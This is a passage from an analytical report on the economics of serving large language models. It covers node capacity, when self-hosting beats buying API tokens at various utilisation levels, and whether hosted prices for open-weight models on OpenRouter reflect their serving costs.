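Rack-scale systems can still serve many sessions at higher speeds. In the same AgentX comparison as the B200, a GB300 system handled about 993 sessions at 72 tokens per second, although it may have used up to 72 GPUs. At 109 tokens per second, the best GB300 result was only five sessions, probably on a much smaller group of chips, so the session count does not fall smoothly as speed rises.

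A single maximum number of users per machine can mislead, because the number depends so much on how fast each user is served. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now describes results as a curve of total throughput against the speed of each request.

These tests also measure load in agents rather than requests. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, a load of 50 means 50 live agents, which can have more than 50 requests in progress when some of them start helpers. In the AgentX data, 44% of sessions started at least one helper, and the median helper ran for 2.3 minutes.

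If three-quarters of developers run an agent in the busiest hour, 384 sessions would serve about 510 developers, and 14 would serve about 19. So "dozens" is still a reasonable estimate for one node at comfortable speeds, but a new node could serve hundreds of developers who accept slow answers.

### What universities report

Few operators publish how many people their machines serve. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from a workshop of mostly Dutch institutions. Nebula, a service at the university VU, runs several open-weight models on two GPUs and has had at most about 35 users at once. That is the highest load so far rather than a measured limit, and capacity also depends on the models' sizes, so multiplying it by four would not give an eight-GPU node's capacity.

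One institution at the workshop counted about 3.5 million requests a month from its network to commercial AI providers. If they all fell within 21 working days of eight hours, that would be 5.8 requests per second. If each took 24 seconds, about 140 would be in progress at once, roughly a third of what DeepSeek's service handled per node. A few nodes could thus serve a whole institution, provided most of its requests are short questions. If many came from coding agents, their long contexts would require far more memory.

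Ahmed and colleagues conclude that usage patterns matter more than the number of users when planning a service. After agents became common, Blablador, a service run by German researchers, had to limit how many requests each user could send. SURF, the Dutch universities' IT organisation, had a similar experience.

The Poisson calculation assumes that people act independently, but students in a class may not. A course at TU Delft has 300 students with weekly assignments. If a lecturer asks them all to start an exercise at the same moment, up to 300 requests arrive together, and a node sized by that calculation would have far too little capacity.

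The serving software can also set a much lower limit than the hardware. In tests reported in *Scalable Engine and the Performance of Different LLM Models* (2025), a university system with four A100s could handle 128 simultaneous requests with a one-billion-parameter Llama, but only two with the 70-billion-parameter version. Each request had a 1,024-token prompt, which needs about 0.34 GB of cache on the larger model, so memory can't explain a limit of two. Total throughput fell as more requests arrived, whereas batching normally raises it. The most likely explanation is that the software was not batching requests effectively.

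## When is running your own node cheaper than buying tokens?

A company that buys tokens pays nothing while its staff are asleep. A company that rents or owns a node pays the same whether the node is busy or idle, so its cost per token depends on how much of the capacity it uses:

cost per token = cost per token at full load ÷ utilisation

A node that produces a million tokens for 40 cents at full load needs $4 to do so at 10% utilisation. Setting this cost equal to a host's price for the same model gives the point where the two options cost the same:

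break-even utilisation = cost per token at full load ÷ hosted price per token

If the host charges $1.60 per million tokens, the node in this example has to be 25% busy to break even. Published estimates of when self-hosting saves money vary widely, mostly because people assume very different utilisation rates and hosted prices.

### How much idle time adds to the cost

In June 2026, Patil measured the effect on three small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B is dense, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and Mixtral 8x7B uses 13 billion of its 47 billion. Llama and Qwen each ran on one H100, and Mixtral ran on two. Patil tested every model with 16-bit and 8-bit weights, at seven average rates from 1 to 200 requests per second. Each request had 512 tokens of random text as input and produced 256 output tokens.

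At Azure's list price of $6.98 per GPU-hour, a million output tokens cost from 21 cents (8-bit Qwen at full load) to $15.25 (16-bit Mixtral at one request per second). That range covers different models and numbers of GPUs. In each set-up, the cost at one request per second was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost at full load. The table shows the results for 16-bit Llama.

| Requests per second | Median wait for first token | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of full-load cost |
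|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | $7.60 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 0.04 s | $1.54 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.05 s | $0.79 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 0.11 s | $0.37 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 0.42 s | $0.32 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 2.6 s | $0.31 | 1.00 |

You hardly need an experiment to get the first row. One request per second yields 256 output tokens per second on any GPU that can keep up, so at $6.98 an hour, a million output tokens cost about $7.60 whichever model is running. Because that cost is the same for every model, 8-bit Qwen, the cheapest set-up at full load, has the largest penalty. The experiment is mainly useful at high load, where it shows how many requests a GPU can take and how long users then wait.

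A service that promises fast answers can't get the lowest costs in the table. Patil considers a contract under which 99% of requests get their first token within 0.3 seconds, with at most 0.05 seconds per token after that. Llama meets it at up to 25 requests per second. Mixtral with 16-bit weights meets it only up to 10 requests per second, and at that rate a million output tokens cost $1.67 instead of 87 cents.

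One request per second, or 86,400 a day, is also a substantial load. The 78 people in *AI-VERDE* together sent about one request every 160 seconds. A $6.98-an-hour GPU reserved for them alone would have cost about $870 per million output tokens.

Patil finds that Mixtral becomes cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro ($12 per million output tokens) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15) at around 1.5 to 2 requests per second. This threshold is probably too high. At low loads, cost is inversely proportional to the request rate, so Mixtral's cost of $15.25 at one request per second falls to $12 at about 1.3. The comparison also omits the API charge for input tokens, although Mixtral's cost includes processing them. With two input tokens for each output token, Gemini costs $16 and Sonnet $21 per million output tokens, so Mixtral is cheaper than both even at one request per second.

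Neither version of the crossover helps much with a decision, because someone content with Mixtral could buy tokens from a hosted small open-weight model for far less than Sonnet's price. At full load, Llama costs about 10 cents per million tokens, counting both input and output. Running it on your own node would break even at 17% utilisation against a hosted price of 60 cents, and at 69% against 15 cents.

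In the repeat on A100s, an older chip priced at $3.67 an hour, the cost at one request per second was 7 to 11.4 times the full-load cost. The penalty is smaller than on the H100 because a slower chip has less unused capacity at the same traffic. Patil also credits the lower hourly price, but that cancels out of the ratio. For 16-bit Llama at one request per second, the A100 costs about $4 per million output tokens, roughly half as much as the H100. At full load, it costs slightly more than the H100. An operator with little traffic therefore does better with a cheaper, slower GPU.

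The absolute costs are less reliable than the pattern. They are based on Azure's high list price, and the figures for Llama and Qwen assume that someone else pays for the second GPU in the machine. If no one does, those figures double. Patil also used random prompts, which never produce cache hits, and switched off speculative decoding. When Patil tried prompts with shared beginnings, caching lowered the cost by 20% to 22% at 100 requests per second and made no difference at 10 or below. Prompts of varying length increased the penalty, to as much as 47.6 times.

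In a live test, traffic rose from 1 to 50 requests per second and fell again. Even in its cheapest minute, each set-up cost 4.5 to 12 times as much as at full load, so the test doesn't confirm the full-load costs. Patil attributes the difference to idle intervals within the averaging period.

### Break-even in months and in tokens

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, asked how many months it takes to earn back the price of the hardware. They assume that the machine runs at full capacity during working hours and replaces an API bill for the same number of tokens:

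tokens per month = tokens per second × 3,600 × working hours per month

API bill = tokens per month × (input price + 2 × output price) ÷ 3

months to break even = hardware price ÷ (API bill − electricity per month)

Small models break even in 0.3 to 3 months, medium ones in 2.3 to 34 and large ones in 4.3 to 69, depending on which commercial model they replace. The next table shows one model of each size. Its last column gives the break-even time against GPT-5 if the company uses only a quarter of the capacity and electricity use falls in proportion.

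| Model and hardware | Tokens per month | Months, against Claude Opus 4 | Months, against GPT-5 | Months at a quarter of the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, one RTX 5090 ($2,000) | 114 million | 0.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b, two A100s ($30,000) | 139 million | 3.9 | 30.9 | 124 |
| Kimi K2, 16 A100s ($240,000) | 507 million | 8.7 | 69.3 | 277 |

If they were used a quarter as much, the two larger machines would take 10 and 23 years to pay for themselves, which is longer than anyone would keep them.

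Pan and colleagues put working time at 160 hours a month, but their token counts correspond to 176. Full use for 176 hours is only 24% of the month, so assuming full use during working hours is less extreme than it sounds. Their throughput figures are very low. They give Qwen3-30B 180 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, while Patil measured 5,300 output tokens per second for a similar model on an H100. The difference is too large for the hardware alone to explain, so Pan and colleagues must be leaving out most of the benefit of batching. With proper batching, the same machines could replace a much larger API bill, if the company has enough work for them.

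Their advice on volume doesn't follow from their formula, though. They recommend small models to firms that use under 10 million tokens a month, citing the break-even time of up to three months. But that result is based on about ten times as many tokens. At 10 million a month, the RTX 5090 takes 28 months to break even against GPT-5. They consider large models viable from 50 million tokens a month, but at that volume Kimi K2 would take more than 55 years to break even.

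Whether running your own node is cheaper depends as much on which provider you compare it with as on volume. Pan and colleagues estimate that self-hosting Llama 3.3 70B breaks even with GPT-5 in 17.8 months. Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, charges $1.04 per million tokens for the same Llama model, according to CueCloud's *Why Open-Source Models Haven't Killed the Big Dogs*. Compared with that price, self-hosting would take almost eleven years to break even.

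Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, start from a monthly rent instead. An A100 on Azure at $3.07 an hour costs $2,241 a month, and dividing that by the API price gives the number of tokens it has to replace:

break-even tokens per month = hourly rent × 730 ÷ API price per token

Renting a GPU continuously costs the same as buying 3.7 billion tokens a month at 60 cents per million, or 14.9 billion at 15 cents. One analysis estimates that a GPU at 70% utilisation produces about 288 million tokens a month, and concludes that price alone can't justify renting one continuously.

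The break-even volumes are right, but the capacity figure, equivalent to about 157 tokens per second at full load, looks far too low. In the same tests, each of 200 users received 21 to 26 tokens per second, depending on the model, or 4,100 to 5,300 in total if all 200 were receiving output at once. That total may be too high, since long conversations from so many users wouldn't fit in the GPU's memory. Patil's A100 produced about 2,900 output tokens per second with 16-bit Llama, one of the models that Olympio and colleagues used. At 70% utilisation, that is 5.3 billion output tokens a month, or 16 billion tokens including the input it processes. One A100 could then break even at either price, if its owner had enough requests to keep it that busy.

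Few small organisations would save money by running their own node. Knoop and Holtmann calculate that, at GPT-5 nano's price, a team using a million tokens a day would need 8,772 days, or 24 years, to recover the cost of an RTX 5090.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs GLM-5 on eight B200s rented at $4 an hour each, which was near the lower end of the market in June and July 2026. The node costs $32 an hour, or $23,360 a month.

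SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* reports that each GPU processes 2,792 tokens per second, counting input and output, when every user gets 50 tokens per second and each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The example treats this as full load, although each GPU can reach 4,134 if users accept slower answers. At 2,792 tokens per second on each GPU, the node can process 80.4 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 40 cents per million.

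GLM-5.1 and 5.2, which are about the same size, sell for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, the average price is $1.73 per million tokens.

| Utilisation | Tokens per month | Node's cost per million | Node's monthly cost | Hosted price of the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 billion | $3.98 | $23,360 | $10,200 |
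| 40% | 23.5 billion | $0.99 | $23,360 | $40,700 |
| 80% | 47.0 billion | $0.50 | $23,360 | $81,400 |

The two options cost the same at 23% utilisation. That is 13.5 billion tokens a month, or about 2,500 people each sending 20 of these long requests every day.

They would also have to spread their requests out. If a fifth of the day's requests come in the busiest hour, as in the previous section's estimate for chat users, a node that is full in that hour is only 21% busy over the whole day. If people use it only on weekdays, the average falls to 15%. So in this example, a node sized for an office's busiest hour would lose money even with as many users as it can serve.

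Renting the node only during working hours would solve this, because it would then need to be 23% busy only during those hours. But GPUs are so scarce in 2026 that a company that gives up its node every evening may not be able to rent one the next morning.

The break-even point also depends on the assumed throughput and rent. Another SemiAnalysis comparison lists only 1,287 tokens per second per B200 for GLM-5 and 5.1 at almost the same speed per user, probably with a different number format or serving set-up. At that rate, the node would have to be 50% busy to break even. It would have to be 51% busy even with the faster set-up if the rent were $8.92 an hour, the early-December figure on Ornn's index.

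### What happened with coding agents

In July 2026, the Belgian research institute imec gave 64 programming tasks to several open-weight models, running them on its own or rented GPUs and through APIs. Its results, in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, show that the hosted price strongly affects whether running your own node is cheaper. The table gives the cost of running all 64 tasks. The ownership cost spreads the purchase price over five years and excludes power and maintenance.

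| Model and hardware | API | Owned, always busy | Owned, 30% busy | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, 4 H200s | $2.13 | $1.90 | $6.33 | $7.19 |
| GLM-5.2, 8 B200s | $92 | $13.84 | $46.12 | $71.23 |

An owner would have to keep the H200s busy 89% of the time to match the price of DeepSeek's API, but the B200s only 15% of the time to match the price of the GLM API. Cache hits make up most of a coding agent's input, and DeepSeek charges so little for them that hardly anyone could undercut it. The same 64 tasks cost $98 with Claude Opus 4.8, which solved about as many of them as GLM-5.2.

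imec later applies the 15% figure to a rented node as well, which is a mistake. At its rental price, a company paying around the clock would need 77% utilisation to match the GLM API. On the other hand, its B200s produced only about 175 output tokens per second in total, while SemiAnalysis' result corresponds to about 2,500 for eight GPUs. Coding tasks have longer prompts, but imec also suspects its speculative-decoding settings. Better tuning would lower the break-even point.

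A single developer cannot keep such a machine busy. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) followed one programmer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, for two 28-day periods. Using Claude Opus through the API cost $8,785. Using GLM-5.1 and 5.2 on four B200 GPUs cost $10,752 if the programmer was charged for the GPUs around the clock, and $2,560 if the programmer was charged for 160 hours and colleagues for the rest.

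Peng and colleagues conclude that sharing the GPUs saved 40% compared with Claude, after adding operating costs and the programmer's time for fixing errors. With GLM, 75% of code changes were fixes, against 46% with Claude. The paper doesn't estimate the cost of buying GLM tokens from a host. The programmer used 906 million of them, which would have cost $1,283 at the listed API price even without a discount for cache hits, half the cost of the shared GPUs. So most of the saving came from switching to a cheaper model, and self-hosting reduced it.

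### Staff and spare machines

CueCloud, a start-up building a GPU cloud, works through a similar example with Llama 3.3 70B on two H100s. The rent is $6,034 a month, and at about 25% utilisation the node matches Together AI's price. CueCloud then adds a second pair of GPUs in case the first fails, half the time of an engineer who costs $250,000 a year, and $1,500 a month for storage, monitoring and other overheads. The total is about $24,000 a month, so the service would have to run at full capacity all month to match Together AI's price.

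CueCloud has an interest in making self-hosting look difficult, and duplicating everything is the most expensive way to guard against failure. A company could instead send requests to a hosted API when its node fails. But someone still has to install updates, control access and restart the server. The next table applies CueCloud's extra costs to the GLM-5 node.

| What the operator pays for | Monthly cost | Break-even utilisation |
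|---|---|---|
| Node at a hyperscaler's own cost ($1.73 per GPU-hour) | $10,100 | 10% |
| Node at $4 per GPU-hour | $23,400 | 23% |
| The same, with half an engineer and $1,500 of extras | $35,300 | 35% |
| The same, with a standby node | $58,600 | 58% |

These extra costs shrink quickly as an operation grows. Peng and colleagues divide an engineer's pay among about 100 developers, or $30 each per month at Taiwanese wages. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a large production assistant that costs roughly $200,000 a year to run on the operator's own hardware, compared with $6 million through a commercial API. The estimate leaves out staff, uses the API's list price and compares different models. Still, the difference would pay for more than 20 of CueCloud's engineers.

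### Why large hosts fill their machines better

imec cites industry figures of 15% to 22% for average GPU utilisation on companies' internal developer tools, and says even well-run installations rarely exceed 25% to 35%. The lower range is close to what the office example gives, with its fifth of requests in one hour and its empty weekends.

A host with customers on several continents gets requests much more evenly through the day. If only 6% of its requests came in the busiest hour, machines that were full in that hour would be 69% busy on average. The host also needs proportionally less spare capacity for random variation in demand.

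A large provider can also fill the remaining idle time with work that isn't urgent, which is why it makes sense to offer discounts for requests that can wait. A lab can use that time for training and research too, as DeepSeek did with its spare nodes at night. SemiAnalysis adds that a large pool of GPUs can switch between reading prompts, generating ordinary answers and generating premium fast answers as demand changes during the day. A small company can do some of this by scheduling automated coding agents overnight, but it needs enough useful work for them.

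DeepSeek's published figures for one day imply utilisation of roughly 55% to 67%, depending on whether the spare night-time capacity counts as part of the service. If a lab ran the GLM-5 node from the example at 60% utilisation and paid a hyperscaler's $1.73 per GPU-hour, a million tokens would cost it 29 cents. A small company that paid $4 per GPU-hour and reached 20% utilisation would pay $1.99, about seven times as much, for the same model, chips and software. Someone who used the small company's cost as the reference price could easily conclude that a lab was selling at a loss when it was making a healthy profit.

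No closed lab publishes its utilisation, so 60% is only a guess for Anthropic or OpenAI. Their demand may follow American working hours more closely than DeepSeek's follows Chinese ones, and fast answers require some spare capacity.

### Reasons other than price

Many organisations run their own models because they can't send their data to another company. Pan and colleagues mention health care and finance, and Pegatron wanted to keep its source code on the company network. An organisation with its own node can also choose when to change models, adapt a model to its work, and send requests without a provider's rate limits. imec recommends buying GPUs for reasons like these rather than to save money.

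Even when data stays in-house, sharing a node can still raise confidentiality problems between departments. Their code and documents sit in the same GPU memory and server logs, and the software may reuse cached prompts across requests. Pegatron therefore separates its departments with access controls and isolated networks, which adds work for the staff who run the node.

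## Do the prices of hosted open-weight models reveal their cost?

Calculating what a model costs to serve requires GPUs, tuned software and many assumptions, but anyone can look up what a host charges for it. That price might serve as an estimate of the cost, because any company with enough GPUs can offer the same open-weight model. If one host charges far more than its costs, another can undercut it, so competition should push the price towards marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request.

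Alderson relied on this argument in March 2026, and some economists do too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly AI was getting cheaper using the lowest price any host charged for each model. They expect hosts of open-weight models to add no significant markup to their GPU costs, so they attribute falling prices for these models to technical progress rather than shrinking profits. Hosted prices would overstate the cost of serving if hosts do add a significant markup, and understate it if hosts sell at a loss.

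### Current prices on OpenRouter

The easiest place to compare hosts is OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. Its page for each model lists the hosts with their prices, speeds and uptime. Customers can choose a host or let OpenRouter pick one for low price, high speed or a balance of the two. According to Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, the default setting weights each host by one over the square of its price, so a host that charges half as much as another gets four times as much traffic. OpenRouter passes on the hosts' prices unchanged and takes a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit.

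The table shows prices in late November 2026, in dollars per million tokens, from OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, *Kimi K3*, *GLM 5* and *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* pages. The last column uses Wickham's mix of tokens for coding agents. The ranges include higher-priced fast service but not the cheapest low-priority service.

| Model | Hosts | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29 | 0.006–0.45 | 0.40–1.80 | 0.024–0.115 |
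| Kimi K3 | 19 | 0.15–4.50 | 9.50–22.50 | 0.59–1.69 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 0.60–1.20 | 1.92–4.00 | 0.23–1.10 |
| Qwen3.5 | 5 | 0.39–0.75 | 2.34–4.50 | 0.31–0.93 |

The highest input price for V4.1 Flash is 75 times the lowest, but the highest blended price is only about five times the lowest. The extreme input prices come from hosts like Relace, which charges 0.6 cents per million new input tokens and 0.5 cents per million cached ones. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each input token, so by the prefill formula, an H100 running at 70% of its peak and costing $2 an hour would process a million new tokens for about 0.6 cents. Relace's input price would therefore just cover the cost of the computation on an H100 that was never idle, and its profit has to come from output and cached input. OpenRouter also shows Relace's prices as the model's headline prices, so a very low input price is good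 advertising.

The host with the lowest list prices isn't always the cheapest. For Qwen3.5, one host charges 39 cents for input and $2.34 for output but gives no discount for cached input, so its blended price is 48 cents. Another charges 60 cents and $3.60, but its blended price is 31 cents because it charges only 12 cents for cached input.

A host with a low price can also be serving a worse version of the model. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks to several hosts of six open-weight models. On multi-step maths, Llama 3.3 70B got between 40% and 75% of the answers right, depending on the host. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best one. Hosts with higher prices were usually faster, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy. The lowest price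 may therefore come from a host that has saved money by degrading the model, and that price is not a fair measure of the cost of serving the model properly.

### Hosts copy the developer's price

Ten of the listings for V4.1 Flash charge the same prices, 30 cents for input and $1.20 for output, and four more advertise discounts from them. Ten of the listings for Kimi K3 charge $3 and $15, which are Moonshot AI's own prices according to SemiAnalysis. Galaxy found the same pattern in July for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that most hosts of popular models on a Chinese marketplace in late 2025 charged within 5% of the developer's official price, although their speeds varied widely.

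The hosts that charge $1.20 for V4.1 Flash provide it at different speeds. SiliconFlow delivers 48 tokens per second to each user and Together delivers 227. Faster service normally costs more to provide, so the identical prices probably don't mean that the hosts have the same costs and that competition has removed their profits.

DeepSeek V4 Pro provides better evidence that hosts copy the developer's price. DeepSeek launched the model in April at $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, as Willison recorded. By June it had cut both prices to a quarter of those levels. Token Monopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* calculated that 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens would cost $91 from DeepSeek, $273 from DeepInfra and $365 from Fireworks. In July, Galaxy found five hosts, including Fireworks, still charging exactly the launch price. Their costs can't have happened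 to equal a price that DeepSeek had set in April and since abandoned.

These hosts could keep their customers partly because DeepSeek's own service is not a perfect substitute. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* reports that use of R1 and V3 on other hosts had earlier grown nearly twentyfold while DeepSeek's share of the tokens fell every month, despite its low price. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the trade-offs DeepSeek made in serving the models. Some customers also don't want to send their data to a company in China.

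Caching gives customers another reason to stay with one host, since a conversation's cache is no use to a competitor. One host of GLM-5 handles 58% of the model's tokens on OpenRouter at the common price of $1.00 and $3.20, while two hosts that charge 40% less have 17% between them. At the popular host, 84% of input tokens are cache hits, so its customers pay an average of 33 cents per million input tokens. Customers of one of the discounted hosts pay 35 cents, because only 51% of their input is cached. (Output is still cheaper there, and the hit rates also depend on what each host's customers do.)

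### What hosts earn

If hosts can keep their prices above the developer's, they should be making a profit, and the available figures suggest that they are. Galaxy reports gross margins of 45% to 50% for companies such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI, and reckons that about half of what customers pay for tokens is spent on GPU-hours. gu-log's *AI Inference Isn't a Commodity* (2026) summarises a SemiAnalysis estimate that hosts' blended gross margins should reach about 60%, with large differences by hardware and speed of service. At these margins, serving costs 40% to 55% of the price, so using the price as the cost would make serving look about twice as expensive as it is.

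These averages are reported or expected, not audited, and low utilisation can turn the profit into a loss. In Galaxy's example, a host rents an H100 for $2.74 an hour, produces 1,000 tokens per second and sells them at 90 cents per million. Its revenue is $3.24 an hour if the GPU is always busy, so it breaks even at 85% utilisation and loses $1.12 an hour at 50%. To reach the margins Galaxy reports, hosts have to rent GPUs for less on longer contracts, tune their software, charge more for speed or keep their GPUs busier.

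Some of a host's margin can also go to the model's developer. An independent host normally pays nothing for training, but Galaxy says some developers give hosts early access to a new model's weights in return for 15% to 30% of the revenue from its tokens. The host gets about ten days to prepare for the surge in demand at release. Its price then includes a contribution to the developer's costs, which a reference price for serving alone should exclude.

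Even a host with no profit may charge more than marginal cost. Most customers want quick answers, which require the host to run smaller batches. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* page lists $3.00 per million new input tokens for an immediate answer, $2.15 for a delayed one and $1.50 for one within 24 hours, so the usual price is twice the lowest Doubleword will accept. Small hosts may also avoid very low prices because customers would take them as a sign of poor quality. Choosing the cheapest host, as Gundlach and colleagues do, reduces both problems but makes the price more likely to come from a degraded model or a temporary promotion.

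### Could the lowest prices be below cost?

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, states that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving. These are the prices of three closed models: Meta's Muse Spark, at $4.25 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5, both at $6. Rolfes estimates that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. Using the midpoint of $7 for all three models, Rolfes calculates margins of −65% for Muse Spark and −17% for the other two.

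Using one cost for every model rules out the possibility that the lower-priced ones cost less to run. The calculation also leaves out what customers pay for input. Rolfes's example task has 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. At Muse Spark's prices, a customer would pay 12.6 cents for it, or $10.50 per million output tokens. If the $7 covers the whole cost of such a task, Muse Spark has a margin of 33%. The $7 figure doesn't apply to open-weight models either. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of V4 Pro at 59 cents per million output tokens, input included. That may be too low, but the actual cost would have to be about twelve times as high to reach $7.

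A stronger reason for doubt is that many low prices come from a model's developer. Unlike a host, a developer may accept a loss on its API to make its model popular, and investors or a parent company can cover that loss. DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost 28 cents per million output tokens in April and now costs $1.32 at peak hours, almost five times as much, although the new version has the same number of parameters. GPU rents less than doubled on Ornn's index between late April and early December, while better software made serving cheaper. DeepSeek's costs can't have risen as much as its price, so at least one of those two prices must have been far from cost.

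State support in China could also lower a developer's prices. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi thinks Chinese labs likely receive some support, but that outsiders probably can't work out how much. One check is whether companies outside China charge much more for the same model. LLM Reference lists DeepSeek's launch prices for V4.1 Flash as 15 cents for input, 60 cents for output and 0.3 cents for cached input, a blended price of 3.8 cents. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out its own GPUs, sells the same model for a blended 3.9 cents. DeepSeek's price can therefore be explained without a Chinese subsidy, unless CoreWeave is also selling at a loss.

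(DeepSeek's launch prices are exactly half of the 30 cents and $1.20 that so many hosts charge. DeepSeek charges more at peak hours, so these hosts may have copied its peak price.)

Independent hosts could be losing money too, and Wickham suspects that some of the cheapest are. Investors have been generous. Maheshwari, in *The Inference Market Map*, mentions a price of $15 billion for Fireworks. That shows Fireworks could afford to sell at a loss, but not that it does, and it charges the common price for V4.1 Flash. Hosts offering temporary discounts are more likely to be selling at a loss. StreamLake, for instance, charges 51% less than the common price for V4.1 Flash.

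A very low price can also be profitable without covering the average cost of a GPU-hour. Galaxy describes hosts that rent dedicated GPUs to a customer by the month, then use them to answer other people's requests when that customer's traffic stops at night. The first customer has already paid for the hardware, so almost any price above the cost of electricity adds to the host's profit. That price is a fair measure of marginal cost at night, but it is too low to support a whole service.

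### What buyers' choices show

Competition between hosts makes open-weight models much cheaper than closed ones, which only their developers and a few licensed partners can sell. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. DeepSeek V3 had 16 hosts, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and Microsoft. The average price of closed models, weighted by usage, was about six times that of open ones, yet closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. In one week in September, customers spent $4.2 million on the main closed models and $142,000 on the main open ones.

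Quality explains only part of this. On average, the open models scored about 90% as high as the closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Many customers also paid for a closed model when a cheaper open one scored higher. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding at about a tenth of the price, but had far fewer users. Nagle and Yue estimate that if every such customer had switched, average prices would have fallen by about 70%, saving $24.8 billion a year across the whole market. That total is very uncertain, because OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less and its customers are unusually willing to try different models.

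Buyers evidently care about more than price and test scores. Nagle and Yue suggest the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, though they can't tell how much each matters. Test scores may also miss differences that matter in daily work. Whatever the reason, a lab can charge well above its costs if its customers don't leave for a model at a sixth of the price.

The sixfold difference does not show that closed labs do so. Nagle and Yue argue that differences in marginal cost can't explain all of it, but they have no data on what a closed model costs to run. If the closed models in their sample needed six times as much GPU time per token, both groups could have the same margin. The comparison also uses only input prices, leaves out discounts for cached tokens, and averages over whatever models people used, so the open models may have been smaller.

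By mid-2026 open-weight models had overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. Tunguz puts their share of tokens at 69% in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, and Galaxy puts it at 75%, up from 27% in January 2025. Their share of revenue must be much lower. If they still cost a sixth as much per token as closed models, 70% of the tokens would bring in only 28% of the revenue.

The discount has become harder to express as one number. In July, Kimi K3 was listed at 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 for both input and output, compared with the average discount of 84% that Nagle and Yue found a year earlier. With the coding mix, Kimi K3's common price of $1.13 is now only 14% below the price of Opus 5.5. V4.1 Flash, at the price most hosts charge, is 94% cheaper than Opus 5.5.

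The move to open models suggests that many buyers respond to price, at least over a year. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But it compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. It also doesn't measure how many customers a host would gain by undercutting its rivals on the same model. Galaxy expects buyers to become more sensitive to price as software agents make more requests, because nobody is waiting for each answer an agent requests.

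### Hosted prices beside measured costs

GLM-5 allows the most direct comparison between a price and a measured cost. The table compares the cost from the previous section's GLM-5 example, which had eight new input tokens for each output token, with hosted prices for the same mix. It does the same for V4 Pro on a GB300. All figures are in dollars per million tokens, input and output combined, and the costs assume the GPUs are busy 60% of the time.

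| Model and hourly cost of a GPU | Cost | Lowest price | Common price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, $1.73 (large owner) | 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| GLM-5, $4.00 (cheap rental) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| GLM-5, $8.92 (spot rent in December) | 1.48 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| V4 Pro, $2.31 (large owner) | 0.11 | 0.48 | 1.93 |

A large company that owns its GPUs would make a good profit on GLM-5 even at the lowest price. A host renting GPUs at $4 would barely cover their cost at the lowest price, and one renting at the December spot rate would lose money even at the common price. The same price can thus be well above one company's cost and well below another's, and a host with an old contract can survive at a price that would put a new host out of business.

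The gap is wider for V4 Pro. DeepSeek offers the lowest price, which is more than four times the measured cost. The prices date from June and July, while SemiAnalysis measured a version from August with faster software. The measurement may also leave out some of the GPUs used for prefill. DeepSeek probably has less efficient chips than the GB300, so its margin could be much smaller than the table suggests.

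For coding agents, the price of cached input matters most. In the last request of SemiAnalysis' typical coding session, nearly all the input comes from cache. For that request on V4.1 Flash, CoreWeave charges about 0.4 cents per million tokens, Together 1 cent and Google 3.4 cents. Google's price for cached input is five times Together's. SemiAnalysis' heavily rounded cost is 0.1 cents, or about 0.17 cents at 60% utilisation. The prices are therefore roughly 2 to 20 times the cost, although the cost was measured at 100 tokens per second and both CoreWeave and Together are faster.

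If the cost to a large owner is the lower limit and the lowest price is the upper limit, GLM-5 costs between 29 and 75 cents per million tokens to serve, so the upper limit is 2.6 times the lower. The range for Kimi K3 is similar, from Wickham's estimate of 25 cents to the lowest blended price of 59 cents. For V4 Pro, the upper limit is about 4.5 times the lower. With the common price as the upper limit instead, the ratio is more than 4 for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and about 18 for V4 Pro.

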